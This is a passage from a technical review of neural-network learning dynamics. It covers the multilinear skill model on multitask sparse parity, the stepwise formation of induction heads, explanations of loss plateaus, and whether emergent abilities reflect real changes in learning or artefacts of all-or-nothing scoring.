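The original model can learn a skill from one example, because a single input with a nonzero gₖ is enough to determine that aₖbₖ should equal *S*. It also needs only one pair of weights per skill. Real networks need far more examples and weights per skill, so Nam and colleagues divided each skill function into smaller pieces.

For data, they replaced gₖ with a fixed number of uncorrelated pieces that add up to it, apart from a scaling factor. Each example of the skill pins down one combination of the pieces. With fewer examples than pieces, some combinations remain undetermined, and training from small weights leaves those near zero. A network trained on one skill behaved roughly as if there were 800 pieces. For a skill with *d* examples of its own in the training set, the predicted strength at the end of training is

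S(1 − √(1 − d/800)) if d is below 800, and S otherwise

By this formula, 400 examples give 29% of full strength, 600 give half, and the last 200 supply the other half.

The square root comes from a questionable step. Nam and colleagues derive the loss on the skill, ½S²(1 − d/800), and then convert it to a strength by assuming that the loss is half the squared shortfall in strength. That assumption holds in the original model, whose output on a skill is always a multiple of the skill function. But with too few examples, the extended model also makes errors unrelated to the skill, which add to the loss. If strength means the correlation with the skill function, as they define it, the extended model's average strength is S·d/800, which grows linearly with d and reaches half strength at 400 examples. Both formulas give full strength at 800.

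For model size, Nam and colleagues divided each skill into four pieces and gave a network with *N* hidden units the first *N* pieces, starting with the most common skill. Ten units would then cover the first two skills and half of the third. As before, they took the number four from a network trained on one skill. Four is plausible because they also constructed a network that computes the parity of three bits with three hidden units and an added constant.

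For α = 0.6, the three extensions give these predictions (the step counts use the same settings as above):

| Skill | Share of examples | Steps to half strength | Training examples for full strength | Hidden units for full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 800 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 2,400 | 4,090 | 8 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 4,700 | 7,830 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 7,400 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 10,500 | 17,700 | 20 |

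The required dataset size grows as k^(α+1), like the takeoff time, because a dataset needs 800/pₖ examples to contain 800 examples of skill *k*. The required width grows only in proportion to *k*, because each skill takes up four units however rare it is.

Only the time curve comes from feedback between weights. The data and size curves describe networks at the end of training, when it no longer matters how quickly the weights grew. In an appendix, Nam and colleagues show that a model with a single weight in place of each product gives the same data and size curves and the same exponents for the total loss. The data curve depends on the number of examples, and the size curve on the number of units. A sharp threshold in either is therefore not evidence that the skill's components amplified each other during training.

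### Comparison with trained networks

The main test used a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units and small random starting weights. For the time curve, Nam and colleagues trained it by plain gradient descent for 30,000 steps, with 4,000 fresh examples per step, and measured each skill's strength every 50 steps. For the other two curves, they varied the dataset size or the network width and trained for up to 500,000 steps. They ran each condition at least ten times.

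The paper describes the model as having a single fitted parameter, which is true of each curve separately, but there are three constants in total (22, 800 and 4). All three come from networks trained on one skill, so the results for five skills are real predictions. In the time experiment, the network's skills appeared at about the predicted times, and the data and width curves also roughly followed the predictions.

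Nam and colleagues also trained a small transformer, with one block and four attention heads, on five skills with α = 0.9. Over five runs, the kth skill reached 5% of full strength in a time proportional to k^1.9, so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long as the first. This extends the result to a very different architecture, but it mainly tests the link between frequency and time, which single weights would also produce. The S-shaped curve of each skill is better evidence for feedback. They did not test the data and size predictions on transformers.

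Nam and colleagues report three ways in which the predictions fail. First, real networks take longer to finish learning a skill than the logistic curve predicts. A network needs several hidden units to compute a parity, and each unit has its own roughly logistic curve. In a three-unit example they worked through, one unit took about twice as long as the other two, so the total rose quickly at first and then approached its final value slowly. A predicted curve that matches the start of the takeoff may therefore not match the end.

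With little data, the network's strength changes more abruptly than the formula predicts. In the model, even a few examples of a rare skill produce some progress, because examples of other skills cannot interfere. A real network uses the same weights for all skills. Nam and colleagues suggest that it fits a few examples of a rare skill as if they were noise in the common skills, though they did not test this. Replacing the square root with the straight line would make the mismatch worse, because the line rises even sooner.

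The width results varied widely between runs. Of ten networks with ten hidden units, one learned the fourth skill to 78% of full strength and the third not at all. Another almost completely missed the second skill but learned the third to 88%. In the other eight, the third skill reached between 52% and 92%, compared with a prediction of 50%. Units usually go to common skills first, but the starting weights can change the order. For these experiments, Nam and colleagues had to replace plain gradient descent with Adam to make narrow networks less likely to get stuck near saddles.

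### What the built-in skills leave out

For skills that are already separate and equally difficult, the multilinear model explains how frequency determines when each one is learned and why its learning curve is S-shaped. It does not explain how a network comes to have separate skills. It also replaces the search for the relevant bits, which is the hard part of sparse parity, with a factor of 22.

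One factor works for all five skills because they differ only in frequency. A skill with four relevant bits would take longer to find than one with three, so it would need its own factor, which can't be calculated from the model. The figure of 800 examples can't be calculated from the model either. About 20 examples would be enough in principle to identify the relevant bits, and the rest are needed because of how this network learns. A different task or architecture would need a new measurement.

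It is also unclear why a real network, whose skills share weights, should behave as if the skills were separate. Nam and colleagues speculate that this happens because training is stage-like. If the weights useful for common skills change much faster than those useful for rare ones, the network learns one skill at a time and the skills hardly interact. Nam and colleagues repeat this argument in their 2025 position paper and describe the model as a diagonal linear network (one in which each feature has its own chain of weights) with skill functions as its inputs. The argument is strongest for the first few skills. The takeoffs of rarer skills overlap, as in the example with five skills, so something else would have to keep those skills from interacting.

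The optimiser matters too, because the logistic curves assume gradient flow. *Physics of Skill Learning* reports experiments on multitask sparse parity in which changing Adam's two averaging constants changed how quickly the total loss fell with training steps and with model size.

### Later revisions

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that a network that has to discover skills can learn them at separate times. Their target is a sum of many functions, each depending on its own hidden direction in the space of Gaussian inputs. The functions' different coefficients take the place of skill frequencies. The learner is a two-layer network with random starting weights, and training can initially pull a unit towards several directions at once.

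If the *j*-th coefficient is proportional to j^(−β), the network learns the *j*-th direction at a time proportional to j^β, apart from logarithmic factors. The unit that learns this direction has made almost no progress just before that time and has nearly finished just after it. The network learns the directions separately because the loss depends on the remaining error. Once one unit has learned a direction, that part of the error disappears, and the other units learn from what is left.

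This replaces Nam and colleagues' central assumption with a theorem, but under restrictive conditions. The hidden directions must be perpendicular to each other and few compared with the number of inputs. The functions must be even and have an information exponent above 2, so that each direction takes a long search to find. The proof by Ren and colleagues that the skills stay approximately separate relies on this difficulty, so the theorem does not cover easier skills. It also does not cover parities of random bits. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) continues this line of theory and traces both plateaus and the one-by-one appearance of features to a single mechanism.

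*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) revises the account of model size. It studies regression tasks that each have several features and share one layer of *N* units. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues proved that the layer with the lowest loss keeps the *N* features with the highest *utility*, which is a feature's importance within its task multiplied by the task's frequency. If a skill consists of four equally important pieces, this rule gives the order that Nam and colleagues assumed, with all the pieces of a common skill ahead of any piece of a rarer one. If the pieces differ in importance, the layer may keep the main feature of a rare task and drop a minor feature of a common one.

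Huang and colleagues also showed how narrow networks lose rare tasks that they could learn if trained on those tasks alone. In one experiment, they withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then presented a batch of it. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch, but updates for the common tasks erased this progress before the next batch arrived. Wide networks kept the progress and built on it. This forgetting doesn't occur in the multilinear model, because examples of one skill can't change the weights of another.

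The assumption of equal difficulty has also been relaxed by Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They argue that the time to learn a skill is proportional to

conditional complexity / frequency

where *conditional complexity* measures how hard the skill is to acquire, given what the network can already do. If this quantity is the same for every skill, the formula reduces to Nam and colleagues' rule. In a test with 64 unrelated two-bit parities, more common tasks tended to come first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The multilinear model would give exactly −1 if all the skills started at the same strength, so frequency accounts for most of the order but not all of it.

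Conditional complexity matters most when one skill builds on another, but the skills in multitask sparse parity are independent. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) treats this independence as one of the task's main limitations and introduces a version in which two control bits can be on at once. The label is then the parity of all the relevant bits from both tasks, so two three-bit tasks combine into a six-bit one. The combined task's inputs are separate from those of the simpler tasks, so its skill function still doesn't overlap with any other. The multilinear model would therefore treat it as another independent skill with its own frequency, and would predict the same takeoff time whether or not the network had already learned the two simpler parities.

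## Circuits whose parts must be learned together

The multilinear model gives each skill two weights and treats everything else as built in. In a transformer, a skill can need several sequential steps, and training has to produce all of them. Researchers have studied this most closely in the *induction head*, a circuit that continues a pattern from earlier in a text. If an unfamiliar name such as "Zorvan Pell" has appeared once and "Zorvan" appears again, the circuit makes "Pell" more probable as the next word.

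### The steps of an induction head

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens. When the current token A has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token B that followed A last time and raises the probability that B comes next. Memorised phrases don't help predict B, because the string is random.

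An attention head computes the weights in its average from scores. Each score is the product of a *query*, computed from the current token, and a *key*, computed from an earlier one. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides the results by their total, so the weights add up to 1. A head *attends* to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head then adds the average to the current token's representation.

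Each attention score depends on only two positions, and nothing at B's position records what came before it, so a single head can't select B for having come after A. A head in an earlier layer has to add that record, so the circuit needs two layers. At B's position, the first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies A's identity into a spare part of B's representation. At the later A, a second-layer head matches its query against these records, attends to B and copies B to the output.

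### Why one finished step does not lower the loss

Take a context of two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image that repeats one of the two. The correct answer is that image's label. Let *q* be the share of the preceding image in the record at each label, *m* the strength of matching, and *v* the strength with which the second head copies its answer to the output. If this head attends only to the two labels, the correct one has a score that is higher by *mq*, and so gets tanh(mq/2) more weight than the other. The loss is

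ln(1 + e^(−v·tanh(mq/2))) ≈ ln 2 − qmv/4

where the approximation holds for small strengths. If any of the three is zero, the loss is exactly ln 2, or 0.693, the same as for an even guess between the two labels. Perfect matching and copying are worthless while the records are empty.

If *m* and *v* are both 10, raising *q* from 0 to 0.1 cuts the loss from 0.693 to 0.010. If they are both 1, the same change cuts it only to 0.668. Early in training, the gradient for each strength is proportional to the product of the other two, as in a product of three weights.

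### Supplying one part at a time

Singh and colleagues, who identified the three interacting subcircuits behind induction heads, began with a toy model of this kind. Training adjusts three vectors until the products of their entries match those of three target vectors:

L = ½ Σ (a*ᵢb*ⱼc*ₖ − aᵢbⱼcₖ)²

*Clamping* a component means fixing it in its finished form throughout training. If *b* and *c* stay at their targets, the equation for *a* becomes

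da/dt = |b*|²|c*|²(a* − a)

and the loss falls exponentially from the first step. Clamping only *c* leaves a product of two vectors, which still has a plateau, but a shorter one. For single weights that start at 0.01, going from three factors to two cuts the wait more than twentyfold. In a real circuit, a plateau that survives clamping therefore suggests that the remaining parts still depend on each other, while a smooth exponential fall suggests that they don't.

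Singh and colleagues applied this test to an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each. They trained it on the two-choice problem above, using images of handwritten characters from 50 classes. Each sequence used labels chosen at random from a set of five, so the network had to find the answer in the context. The loss first plateaued at ln 2, where the network gave equal probability to the two labels in the context. Its accuracy there was 50%, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. After the takeoff, its accuracy was 99.99%, and it also handled new image classes and new pairs of labels.

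Copying trained weights from another network was a poor way of clamping. The second layer learned much faster when the copied first-layer weights came from a network with the same starting weights as its own. Each network stores the records in its own part of the representation, so a second layer with different starting weights has to learn where they are. Singh and colleagues therefore fixed the *activations*, the numbers that a part passes on, and followed the learning of a single second-layer head.

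| Supplied from the start | Behaviour of the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Sudden fall, lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Almost unchanged |
| The whole first layer | Sudden fall, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying of the answer | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying of the answer | Nearly exponential fall |
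| Everything up to and including matching | Smooth exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the first layer, matching and answer copying are the three parts that depend on each other. Most earlier work had concentrated on matching and assumed that copying was easy. The table also shows that attention to the previous token achieves little until the network can copy that token forward and read it. The saving from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations when they supplied the first layer may come partly from an easier setup, because they presented the records separately from the labels, whereas a real network adds the two together.

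The loss fell exponentially when matching was supplied at full strength, and more slowly at partial strengths. With none supplied, the usual plateau and takeoff returned.

Answer copying develops smoothly if matching is present from the start of training. In an ordinary run it appears suddenly, even when it is measured by inserting perfect matching into each saved copy of the model and checking the loss. This measurement therefore doesn't show how answer copying would develop if matching were present throughout training. The Pythia experiment that transplanted attention patterns between saved copies has the same limitation.

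### Which part the data delays

Singh and colleagues then made the task harder in two ways. Adding image classes delayed the takeoff, and clamping showed that matching had become slower to learn but answer copying had not. Adding labels made answer copying much slower to learn and did not affect matching. This makes sense because more classes require finer distinctions between images, and more labels require them between outputs. Both changes also increase the number of different training sequences, but that alone would not explain why each delays a different part. When only the first layer was clamped, both changes delayed the takeoff, so the two causes could not be told apart.

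*The emergence of sparse attention* measured the combined effect on a related task, in which a network has to recall the partner of a given token from a list of pairs. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) fits the length of the plateau with

T = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary makes the wait about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it about 4.8 times as long.

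In language models, Olsson and colleagues had already made the previous-token step easier by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head replaces the key at position *j* with a mixture

s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where training sets *s* between 0 and 1. A token's key can then contain information about the token before it, without any help from an earlier layer. They measured *in-context learning*, the improvement in predictions that comes from the preceding text, by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. One-layer transformers, which normally show very little of it, developed it with smeared keys, and deeper ones developed it earlier than usual. Unlike a clamp, this change does not supply the finished step, because the network still has to learn *s*. It does show that the missing first step was holding back the rest.

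### Reddy's nested steps

In Singh and colleagues' toy model, no component can improve the output on its own. Reddy (2023) argues in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* that one part of the circuit does help early in training, and that learning it makes the others easier to learn.

Reddy's network received eight items, each followed by one of 32 possible labels, and then a target item from a class that had appeared in the context. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer perceptron that chose the target's label. Accuracy on unfamiliar classes first rose slowly as the network learned to choose one of the labels in the context, which raised the chance of a correct answer from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then jumped, and at the same moment the first layer's head began to attend to the previous token and the second layer's head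 to the correct label.

To explain the sequence, Reddy reduced the network to three numbers. Let *N* be the number of pairs in the context and *M* the total number of labels. The first head's preference for the previous token is a score *u*, which gives that token a share

q = e^u / (e^u + N)

of the record. Matching has strength *m*, as before, so the correct label's score is higher by *mq*. The other 2*N* tokens have a score of zero, and the second head's weight on the correct label is therefore

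e^(mq) / (e^(mq) + 2N)

The classifier gives each label a score of *v* times the attention on that label. The correct label then leads every other label in the context by

z = v(e^(mq) − 1) / (e^(mq) + 2N)

and every label outside the context by

z′ = v·e^(mq) / (e^(mq) + 2N)

Applying softmax to these scores gives the loss

ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (M − N)e^(−z′))

There is one exponential inside another inside a third, and each belongs to one layer. Now let all three numbers start at zero. Both *z* and *z′* contain the factor *v*, so the gradients for *m* and *u* are zero. The gradient for *v* is not, because even evenly spread attention distinguishes labels in the context from labels outside it. With *N* = 8 and *M* = 32, expanding the loss gives the early equations

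dv/dt ≈ 0.044,  dm/dt ≈ 0.0060v,  du/dt ≈ 0.0054mv

These equations have the same form as those for a staircase target, in which learning one bit provides the signal for learning the next. Here the parts are learned in the reverse of the order in which they compute: first the classifier, then matching, then attention to the previous token.

The exponentials make the loss fall steeply at the end of the plateau, which Reddy calls a cliff in the loss landscape. At the start, *q* is only 1/9, and the matching strength would have to be about 25 for the second head to put half its attention on the correct label. Once the first head attends fully to the previous token, a strength of 2.8 is enough. As *u* and *m* grow together, the effect of a small change in either increases rapidly.

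The account predicts trouble if the early task disappears. If the context always contains every possible label, so that *M* = *N*, naming a label from the context is no better than guessing. The gradient for *v* is then zero at the start too, and with eight labels the loss near the origin is

ln 8 − 0.0057mv

This is the saddle of the two-weight network, and *u* enters only through an even smaller term. When Reddy trained with eight labels in total, two of six runs found the in-context solution and the other four moved slowly towards a worse one. The full two-layer network also became unreliable.

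In the formula, the loss falls if *m* and *v* are both positive, but it also falls if both are negative, which is where the bad runs can go. In that case, the second head attends away from the correct label, and the classifier treats attention to a label as evidence against it. Singh and colleagues sometimes saw a version of this in trained networks when their task had only two labels in total. A head attended to the wrong label, and the network subtracted that label from a copy of both.

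The two models are therefore more similar than they first appear. Reddy's model starts at a saddle when there is no early task, as the three-vector model does, and its parts take off in sequence when there is one. The same sequence probably occurred in the experiment of Singh and colleagues, since their network had five labels, only two of which were in the context, and it reached the loss for guessing evenly between those two before the takeoff. However, Reddy's reduced model builds in the copying of the previous token, a step that the clamping results suggest takes considerable time to learn.

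### A plateau with a slight slope

In Reddy's reduced model, matching has some effect even before the first head has learned anything, because an evenly spread record still contains a little of the right item. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, calculated small initial signals of this kind for a different task and found that the signals determine how long the plateau lasts.

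The training sequences move between ten states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each sequence has its own random table of these probabilities. A two-layer transformer first learns to predict each state according to its overall frequency in the sequence. After a plateau, it abruptly forms a statistical version of an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came after them.

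Because all states are interchangeable, Gibson and colleagues could simplify the network. The takeoff then depends mainly on two numbers, the first head's preference *u* for the previous state and the matching strength *m*. A rough averaging argument gives a loss whose first non-constant term is proportional to −*um*, which makes the starting point a saddle. Training consistently makes both numbers positive, although by this argument it should be equally likely to make both negative.

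The rough argument leaves out two small effects. A sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state helps a little even without matching. This makes *u* grow. The other effect comes from evenly spread attention in the first layer. At a state that often follows the current one, the record contains slightly more of the current state than it does elsewhere, which makes *m* grow. For sequences of length *N*, the rates on the plateau are approximately

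dm/dt ≈ I·H_N / (3N)  and  du/dt ≈ F / (3N)

where *I* and *F* are constants that depend on the random tables (*F* is about 0.08 here) and H_N = 1 + ½ + … + 1/N, which grows like ln *N*. Both numbers grow steadily, even from exactly zero, whereas a pure product would never leave that point. The loss barely changes until they are around 1, where the softmax functions create a cliff.

To test this, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random one, which removes the direct signal for *u*. Then only the product term can make *u* grow, at a rate proportional to *m*. Since *m* still grows in proportion to time, *u* should grow in proportion to time squared, and they found that it did.

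The equations also predict that the wait is proportional to *N*/H_N when the network predicts only the state after the full sequence, so lengthening the sequences from 256 to 1,024 states should make the wait about 3.3 times as long. The prediction held for the simplified network and for a transformer without its first perceptron. A modified form also held for standard training on every position, with plain gradient descent and a simple position encoding. More sophisticated optimisers and position encodings had effects the theory does not capture.

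The wait can also determine whether the circuit forms at all. When the training data came from a fixed collection of tables, the network could memorise the tables instead. With fewer than about 94 tables, it did so before the induction head had time to form, and close to that number the outcome depended on the random initialisation. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of previous-state attention, without changing what the network could compute, the number of tables needed for an induction head to form roughly doubled.

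### Testing other explanations of a plateau

A plateau might have other causes, such as a barrier that the network crosses by chance or many small pieces of knowledge that it learns one by one. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, tested seven possible explanations on a small transformer. Each input was a string with *K* possible answers, followed by a selector that determined the correct one. Within a few hundred steps, the network learned to spread its probability evenly over the *K* answers, ignoring the selector. The loss then stayed near ln *K*, sometimes for thousands of steps, before dropping sharply.

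| Proposed explanation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Noise helps the network cross a barrier | Raising the learning rate about sevenfold made the wait 3.6 times as long | Rejected |
| The network learns the strings one by one | Halfway through the wait, accuracy was below 80% on all 200 sampled strings | Rejected |
| More possible answers lengthen the wait | No effect between 5 and 36 answers, for a fixed number of examples | Rejected |
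| Gradients from different groups of examples cancel out | The wait did not grow with the number of groups | Rejected |
| Wrong labels push the network off the plateau | With 20% wrong labels, the wait was 16 times as long | Rejected, but wrong labels also make the task harder |
| A linear network can escape too | It was still at ln *K* after 30,000 steps | Rejected |
| The curvature of the loss becomes more uneven as *K* grows | No clear trend | Inconclusive |

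The evidence against a barrier is consistent with the saddle explanation, as are Sahasrabudhe's measurements on the plateau, where the loss surface curved slightly downwards in at least one direction. Changing the learning rate does not isolate the effect of noise, because it also changes the size of each step. Reducing the batch size, which adds noise without changing the learning rate, had a weaker effect in the same direction, making the wait up to 1.8 times as long, measured by data processed. The linear network is less informative about learning speed because it cannot represent the required interaction between string and selector.

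The wait grew with the number of distinct examples, *D*, roughly as *D*^1.19. Sahasrabudhe has no explanation for the exponent. The selector began to affect the output about halfway through the wait, well before the loss fell, and one first-layer head was especially important during the takeoff. Sahasrabudhe suggests that gradient noise holds the network near the even guess, but did not measure the direction of the noise, which would test this. Most results come from a single random start per condition, and where there were three, the waiting times varied widely. The experiments also did not clamp anything, so they don't show whether the head that reads the selector and the later steps that use it delay each other.

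### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from transformers with two attention layers and artificial data. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, including language models with up to 13 billion parameters. In those with more than one layer, induction heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In-context learning rose sharply in the same window, and the total loss had a visible bump. This makes it likely that large models go through a similar takeoff, but the induction heads and the rise in in-context learning could have a common cause. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not repeat this experiment on their full-scale models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational.

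Removing one head at a time can also make an important circuit look unimportant. In the network of Singh and colleagues, several second-layer heads became induction heads, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy by at most a percentage point or two. Yet the network could learn the task with any one of them as the only active head in that layer, although more slowly. A large model has many more heads, so a small effect from removing one is weak evidence that the circuit is unimportant.

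The order of learning may differ too. Many language models use the same weights to represent tokens at the input and output. Reddy notes that this could align the classifier with the labels from the start and make the slow first phase unnecessary. Perceptron layers, which the smallest models leave out, also allow other circuits. In the transformer of Gibson and colleagues, the induction circuit ran mainly through the first perceptron, although the basic computation was the same. They also found a different circuit, which averages information about all neighbouring pairs in the sequence and uses a later perceptron to turn the average into a prediction. With a large enough representation and enough varied data, a simplified version of this second circuit predicted new sequences about as well as an induction head. In-context learning in a large model therefore doesn't prove that the model relies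 on induction heads, or that it learns in the same order as small models do.

Clamping parts of a larger model during training would give more direct evidence. Singh and colleagues estimate that each step of such an experiment takes about three times as much compute as a measurement on a saved copy. They add that the total compute could still be lower, because a network with some parts already supplied may need far fewer steps to learn the rest.

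## Composite tasks whose score is a product of simpler abilities

In an induction head, each part learns slowly until the others are in place, so the loss falls suddenly. The score on a composite task can rise suddenly even when the abilities it requires don't depend on each other in this way. Suppose a task has two steps, which a model gets right with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and an answer counts as correct only if both steps are right. If errors are independent, the score is q₁q₂, which can stay low for a long time while both probabilities improve steadily.

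This is a *product in scoring*. In a *product in learning*, such as the two-weight network, the components also speed up each other's growth. The same task can involve either kind, depending on the loss. If training rewards only complete answers, the expected reward is q₁q₂, and its slope with respect to q₁ is q₂. The first step then gets almost no signal while the second is nearly always wrong. A logarithmic loss turns the product into a sum:

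−ln(q₁q₂) = −ln q₁ − ln q₂

The slope with respect to q₁ is now −1/q₁, whatever q₂ is. Language models learn from text with a loss of this kind, summed over tokens. Multiplying token probabilities therefore doesn't by itself delay learning one token of an answer until another is learned, although the steps needed to produce a single token can still depend on each other inside the network.

### A diffusion model that combines shape, colour and size

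*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied composite abilities in a small diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The model received labels for shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), and had to draw a matching object. The training data contained four of the eight combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles.

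The *concept distance* of a new combination is the number of attributes in which it differs from the nearest training combination. Small red triangles, large blue triangles and small blue circles are at distance 1, and small blue triangles are at distance 2. To score the model, Okawa and colleagues generated 50 images per combination, checked the attributes with three classifiers, and counted an image as correct only if all three attributes were right.

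The model drew roughly correct shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch (pass through the training data), but it strongly favoured red, the majority colour, until about the 10th. It learned to draw the blue combinations at distance 1 around the 20th epoch, and small blue triangles around the 40th. When Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth attribute, the model again learned nearer combinations before farther ones. The order held only partly for photographs of faces, where the model learned one unseen combination before the training combinations.

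To explain the late, sudden rise, Okawa and colleagues proposed a simple formula. A combination needs *n* abilities. At each step, the network learns each missing ability with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never forgets it. The probability that it has all *n* after *t* steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With *p* = 0.01, a single ability has a probability of 0.63 at step 100 and 0.90 at step 230, while a combination of eight abilities has probabilities of 0.03 and 0.43 at the same steps.

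The formula produces a delay but not a faster rise. The probability of having learned a single ability rises from 10% to 90% in about 219 steps, while the probability of having learned the whole combination takes about 294. The combination looks more abrupt on a logarithmic time axis because its rise starts at step 138 instead of step 10. Doubling the number of abilities adds only about 69 steps to the delay. The smooth curve is an average over many runs. Within one run, the model learns each ability in a single step, so the formula assumes that the simple abilities are learned suddenly and does not explain why.

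### All-or-nothing scores on long answers

The same arithmetic applies to trained models of different sizes. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) starts from the smooth fall in loss per token as models grow. A loss of ℓ on a token means the model gives the correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ). If all *L* tokens of an answer must be right and errors are independent, the accuracy is e^(−Lℓ).

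Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in size halves the loss per token:

| Relative model size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chance that one token is right | 20% | 45% | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten tokens are right | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% |
| Expected wrong tokens out of ten | 8.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

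Accuracy on ten-token answers stays below 2% for the first three models and then climbs quickly, while the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly throughout. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because the second model gets about one answer in 3,000 right and would almost certainly score zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of tokens that had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text,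 and the other gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. Larger versions of a small transformer were steadily better at classifying single handwritten characters, but the gain with size was sudden when the model had to get several characters in a row right. The researchers acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, and do not claim that all emergent abilities are artefacts.

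Berti and colleagues criticise the emergence score used to search for jumps in BIG-Bench. The score divides the total gain by a typical gain between neighbouring models. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a score of 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence despite the large final jump.

### Jumps that survive a continuous measure

The argument about long answers doesn't apply when the answer is a single choice. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints saved during training. On MMLU, a test with four-option questions, accuracy stayed near the guessing rate of 25% until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The threshold was about the same for all three model sizes, and also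 for a Chinese exam and for math word problems in English and Chinese.

Picking the most probable option is still all-or-nothing, so for the two exams Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option, which stayed flat until the threshold too. They also measured the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but until then it was never better than 0.75, which a model that knows nothing can score by giving every option 25%. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that jumps in the LaMDA models' performance disappeared under a continuous metric. A smooth Brier curve is good evidence of gradual learning only where the score is better than that of an even guess.

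This is the strongest reply to the scoring argument, but it doesn't show that learning itself involves a product. A single exam answer may require the model to use several facts or steps, and if these improve independently, their success rates could also multiply. We can't tell from the output alone whether the components improve independently or delay each other.

Later work also found jumps under continuous measures. Baherwani and colleagues found them in the token probabilities they tracked in Pythia. Zhao and colleagues scored small addition models by the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the runs still fell into two clusters.

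By late 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, and that researchers still cannot tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) keeps the scoring argument for long chains of steps, but looks to learning curves and probes of the network's internals for evidence that the computation itself has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a claim of emergence stronger if it survives changes of metric, prompt and test subset, and a check of the mechanism.

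### Telling the two products apart

Four tests can help to separate a product in learning from a product in scoring:

| Test | Product in learning | Product in scoring only |
|---|---|---|
| Score each component separately | Components stay weak, then take off close together | Each component improves on its own schedule |
| Use a continuous measure with partial credit | The plateau remains | Gradual improvement becomes visible |
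| Clamp one component throughout training | The others learn sooner, with a shorter plateau or none | The others' own curves stay the same |
| Start one component with larger weights | The others take off sooner | Only that component changes |

The clamping test has to track the other components' own learning curves, because fixing one component raises the composite score whether or not the components affect each other's learning. If q₁ is fixed at 1, the score q₁q₂ becomes q₂ even when q₂ develops exactly as before. Changing the initialization scale of the whole network doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Each component usually passes through several layers, so smaller initial weights delay all of them in both cases.

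The order of learning doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, since both predict that a composite task is learned after its components. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found this order in most cases, in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, reanalysed the published learning curves and compared each composite's own components with unrelated simple tasks. When the tasks were related, the order was slightly more consistent across models by one measure and less consistent by another.

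### Applying the tests to the diffusion model

Okawa and colleagues define the composite score as the product of the scores for shape, size and colour. This product cannot affect training, because small blue triangles never appear in the training data. The separate scores suggest that multiplication also explains little of the final jump. For small blue triangles, the model got shape and size right early, but colour stayed poor until late in training. When two factors are close to 1, the product roughly equals the third, so the composite score rose suddenly because the colour score did.

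Okawa and colleagues also plotted an additive measure as a continuous alternative, and it rises more smoothly. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because averaging makes a jump smaller without making it more gradual. If shape and size are already at 1 and colour jumps from 0 to 1, the average of the three jumps from 0.67 to 1.

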